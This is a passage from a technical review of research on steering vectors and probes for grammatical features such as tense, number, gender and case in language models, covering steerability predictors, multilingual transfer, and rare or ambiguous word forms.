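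Suppose four pairs have the differences (1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). All four points lie on one line, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), but the differences point in different directions, and their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is only 0.58. Now suppose each difference has a value of 10 in the same dimension and random values in 100 others, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The intrinsic dimension is about 100, yet the average cosine similarity to the steering vector is above 0.99. The second set is much better suited to steering, despite having about 100 times as many dimensions.

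### What predicts whether steering works?

Bhattarai and Alhanai compared such measures in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions: 26 about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector from pairs in one half and tested it on the other half. They measured steerability by how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength.

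The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of steering vector)² ÷ (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

A high ratio means the gap between the two classes is large compared with the variation within them. The researchers also measured mean alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's difference. They measured manifold capacity, which is based on the fewest dimensions a random projection can have while keeping the two classes separable. They used Two-NN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the paired differences.

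The table gives the correlations with steerability across all six models. "Controlling for layer" means removing average differences between layers, so that a measure cannot correlate with steerability just because both change with depth. "Controlling for dataset" does the same for differences between question sets.

| Measure | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.74 |
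| Mean alignment | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Once the researchers controlled for layer, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 55% of the variation in steerability (0.74 squared), and intrinsic dimension for less than 1%. Higher intrinsic dimension went with better steering for truthfulness and safety but worse steering for personas.

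Of these results, the correlation of 0.33 comes closest to supporting the compression claim. Within a single dataset, layers where the paired differences had more dimensions tended to be somewhat easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai think intrinsic dimension probably tracks changes with depth. Intrinsic dimension is also a different quantity from the PCA counts for whole layers, so the correlation cannot confirm a claim about those counts.

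To find out why the signal-to-noise ratio predicts successful steering, the researchers created artificial activations by adding up known directions, one of which represented the target feature. They then computed a difference of means and compared it with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched, compared with 0.90 for mean alignment and −0.42 for intrinsic dimension. This suggests that a high ratio predicts successful steering because it indicates that the difference of means is close to the true direction. In a real model the true direction is unknown, and the correlations with steerability do not show that better separation causes better steering.

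Braun (2025) reached similar conclusions in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and also when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

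The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The seven versions produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors for the same feature therefore does not prove that one of them is wrong.

Neither study tested tense, number or any other grammatical feature, and both scored choices between given answers instead of generated sentences. The measures would be easy to compute from matched pairs for grammar, but massive activations could distort them here too. If the two class averages are 10 apart and each class has a total variance of 1,000, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05. If one word in 1,000 in each class then has a value of 8,000 in one dimension, the ratio falls to about 0.0008, although the other words are as easy to steer as before. Bhattarai and Alhanai mostly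 avoid this problem by using only the last token of each prompt.

Even a good geometric measure could not fully predict how well grammatical steering works. At a given layer, Klerings and colleagues used the same tense vector for free sentences, repetition and temporal translation. Any measure computed from the training examples would therefore be the same for all three tasks, but steering was much more successful in free sentences.

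## Do the results hold for other languages and for rare or ambiguous forms?

Edits of number and gender also work in languages other than English, and a direction found in one language can often change the next word in another. There is less evidence for generated text, and it covers only four languages. Researchers have barely tested steering on rare forms, forms with several functions, or words split into several tokens, though they have measured how these affect probes.

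### Features shared between languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of language and property to find grammatical features that a model uses in many languages. They studied Llama 3, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers designed it for all 23 languages in the study.

For each property, the researchers listed the 32 most influential sparse autoencoder features in each language. They measured overlap as the number of features the lists shared divided by the number that appeared on any list. The overlap reached 50% for some properties. For two languages, 50% means that about 21 of the 32 features are on both lists. Two random lists would share almost none, because the autoencoder has about 32,800 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was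 similar in both models, so sharing features does not seem to require balanced training data.

However, the autoencoder may favour shared features because its training text was mostly English. Replacing Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 93% of the activations' contribution to Llama's predictions in English, but 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. Some of what the autoencoder missed could be specific to Turkish or Chinese.

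The researchers then removed features and tested the probes again. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features reduced the average performance of Llama's probes to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. So the probes rely mostly on a small set of features. But the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on those probes, so the drop does not show that Llama depends on them to generate text.

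### What the edits did to translations

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how the edits affected translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They edited tense, number and gender, except for gender in Turkish, which does not mark it. In some test sentences, the tense of one verb determined the tense of the next, as in *Louis marche parce qu'il est* ("Louis walks because he is") and *Louis marchait parce qu'il était* ("Louis walked because he was").

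Clamping one feature often changed the probe's label for the finished translation, but for some properties it often failed. With 64 examples per setting, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

The best steering strength differed between properties and languages, so a shared feature doesn't guarantee that one strength works everywhere. On more natural sentences, some of the same edits failed and others produced degenerate text. The score also doesn't measure whether a steered translation is still accurate.

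### Does a direction from one language work in another?

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested 15 languages, though not all of them for every construction, and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In each language, they trained a single direction to switch the model's next word. They then tested that direction in the other languages by swapping the part of the activation along it between two matched sentences.

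For number, one Italian pair was *l'uomo vicino alla tavola è* ("the man near the table is") and *gli uomini vicino alla tavola sono* ("the men near the table are"). For gender, the sentences had a man's or woman's name followed by a pronoun such as *lui* ("he") or *lei* ("she").

In all four models, directions from other languages changed the next word significantly more than the controls did. In one control, the model had to predict unrelated words, such as *dog* after a singular subject and *run* after a plural one. This control matters because trained directions can sometimes force arbitrary words, as Arora and colleagues found in English. Edits also generalised to other grammatical continuations, which makes it less likely that the directions only linked translations such as *is* and *è*.

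Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Language family predicted transfer less consistently, and model size had no clear effect on its own. A number direction from English would therefore probably work better in Dutch than in Farsi.

Boguraev and colleagues measured only next-word probabilities, and they trained their directions instead of taking a difference of means. Their gender test also concerns people's names, not the grammatical gender of nouns, such as the German masculine *der Tisch* ("the table").

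Articles offer a simple way to score gender in generated text. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) reports that the article matched the profession noun in gender in 97.4 to 100% of translations into Italian, Spanish and French. However, researchers should check both words after steering, because an edit could produce a mismatch such as *la professore*, a feminine article with a masculine noun.

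### Probe results by language

Li and Subramani probed inflection in six languages, but their steering experiment appears to cover only English. They say that analyses beyond the main probing results use English unless noted otherwise, and they name no other language for steering.

The table shows linear-probe results from halfway through the network for the five other languages. Goldfish is a family of small models with the same architecture, each trained on a similar amount of text in a single language.

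| Language | Words in the data | Goldfish accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44,166 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.387 |
| French | 115,847 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.538 |
| German | 84,710 | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.546 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.670 |
| Turkish | 20,881 | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.472 |

Turkish has the lowest accuracy in both models. Li and Subramani attribute this to its agglutinative grammar, which builds words from chains of endings. For example, *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") consists of *ev* ("house"), *ler* (plural), *imiz* ("our") and *de* ("in").

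The amount of data could also explain the gap. The Turkish data contain about 3.1 forms per lemma, close to the 2.9 in Russian, which has the highest accuracy in Qwen. But each Turkish form occurs only 1.8 times on average, compared with 3.2 in Russian, so the Turkish probes have fewer training examples. Retraining the Russian probes on 20,881 words would help separate the two explanations.

The Chinese results provide little evidence about inflection, because Chinese nouns and verbs hardly change form. In one test set, 6,021 of 6,324 words were either "singular" nouns or "base" verbs, and only three were plurals, so a probe can score well by distinguishing nouns from verbs.

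Repeating the steering experiment in Turkish would probably add little if a linear probe scored the results again, because the arithmetic that produces the high flip rates does not depend on the language. Scoring the Turkish text that the steered model generates would be a more useful test.

### Rare forms

Comparatives such as *taller* and superlatives such as *tallest* together make up about 1.3% of Li and Subramani's English data. Probes recognise them less accurately than common forms. These are averages over all layers:

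| Model | Plural, linear | Comparative, linear | Comparative, MLP | Superlative, linear | Superlative, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller version) | 0.983 | 0.817 | 0.910 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.972 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.688 | 0.736 |

The test set has only 76 comparatives and 52 superlatives, so each figure is uncertain by several percentage points or more. BERT scores much higher with an MLP probe, which suggests that the linear probe causes some of the difficulty. Li and Subramani fitted the linear probe with a form of least squares, which can give low scores to a very rare class.

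They do not report how rarity affects steering, and it can't be inferred from their overall flip rates. If the 1,000 steered words had the same proportions as the data, only about 12 were comparatives or superlatives. Even if every edit to those words had failed, the flip rate would have fallen by 1.2 percentage points.

One expected problem is a noisy class average. Its random error has a typical length of:

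√(total variance of the class ÷ number of examples)

With a total variance of 1,000, about 200 English superlatives would give an error of roughly 2.2, which is tolerable if the gap between classes is 10. The Russian test set has only three superlatives, which implies about ten in the training set. The error would then be about 10, as large as the gap.

A narrow vocabulary could be a bigger problem for English. If *best* and *most* account for many of the superlatives, the steering vector will partly encode their meanings. Using many different superlatives, each paired with its plain form, would reduce this effect.

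### Words split into several tokens

When a word is split into several tokens, Li and Subramani's probes use the representation of the last token, which at the start of the network mainly encodes a fragment of the word. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe identified the lexeme of Russian words with only 0.315 accuracy at 0% depth but 0.960 at 25%. In the Russian Goldfish model, accuracy was already 0.896 at the start. This is probably because Qwen splits more Russian words, and attention then brings information from the earlier fragments to the last one.

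Splitting also affects vector arithmetic. Li and Subramani tested English analogies by computing *king* − *man* + *woman* and checking how highly *queen* ranked among the words closest to the result. Vectors for whole words worked much better than averages of fragment vectors in every model they tested.

Neither result comes from a steering experiment, but both suggest ways steering could fail. Suppose 30% of the past-tense examples end in a separate token *ed* and no present-tense examples do. An early-layer difference of means would then include 30% of whatever distinguishes *ed* from an ordinary whole-word token, so the vector could encode a spelling fragment as well as tense.

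Splitting a word into tokens could also change the best moment for an edit. In the English examples from Klerings and colleagues, a single edit worked just before the verb. In Turkish, *geldi* means "came" and *gelecek* means "will come". If the model writes *gel* as a separate token, the tense is still open after that token, so an edit before the verb might be too early. Steering at every token would avoid this problem but could make the steering too strong elsewhere.

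### One form with several functions

*Walk* is an infinitive in *they want to walk* and a present-tense verb in *they walk*. Li and Subramani's English categories label both uses "base", and they acknowledge that they did not examine such cases separately. A vector towards "base" therefore has no single grammatical target. If it turned *she walked home* into *she walk home*, the probe's "base" label would be correct, but the sentence would be ungrammatical because *she* requires *walks* in the present tense.

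Ambiguity can also hide a successful edit. *They cut the bread* can be past or present, so changing its tense may not change any words. These effects on steering are expected for English verbs but have not been measured.

Even without steering, the effects of shared forms may depend on the language. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) examines errors in which a verb agrees with the wrong noun. Shared forms affect how often people make these errors in English, German and Russian, but apparently not in Turkish. Word probabilities from Turkish language models were broadly consistent with the human data.

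#### German articles

The German words for "the" provide a more direct test of editing. Six forms cover twelve combinations of gender and case, the marking of a noun's role in the sentence:

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

In German, changing *der* to *die* can mean changing masculine to feminine in the nominative, or changing a feminine noun from dative to nominative. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied whether models treat these as separate changes. They hid articles in German sentences and computed how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different article. They used these changes to learn one direction in weight space for each pair of gender and case combinations, and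 trained each direction not to affect the other combinations.

In six models, the edits still often affected combinations of gender and case outside the pair, and different edits changed many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models at least partly memorise which articles go with which contexts, instead of relying only on rules for gender and case. A simpler possibility is that an edit makes *die* more likely in general, which would affect other combinations even if the model also represents gender and case separately.

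These experiments measured a side effect of editing ambiguous forms, but they changed the model's weights, which affects every token. Steering changes activations and can target a single token, so it may be more precise. But a German article comes before its noun, so in models that generate text from left to right, steering the article from *der* to *die* could make the model produce a different noun instead of changing the grammar around the same one.

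#### Plurals in different cases

Even an unambiguous plural may not correspond to one direction. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) uses word embeddings, which are vectors based on the contexts in which words occur, and subtracts each singular noun's vector from its plural's. The resulting vectors vary systematically with case. Earlier studies found the same pattern for the six cases of Russian and the 14 cases of Finnish.

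If a language model represents the plural differently in each grammatical case, a vector averaged over all cases would keep only what the cases have in common. Suppose the change from singular to plural is (3, 2) in the nominative and (3, −2) in the genitive. The average is (3, 0), which might still make a noun plural but would not help the model choose the right ending. Researchers could test this by computing a plural vector for each case and comparing how often each vector, and their average, produces the correct form.
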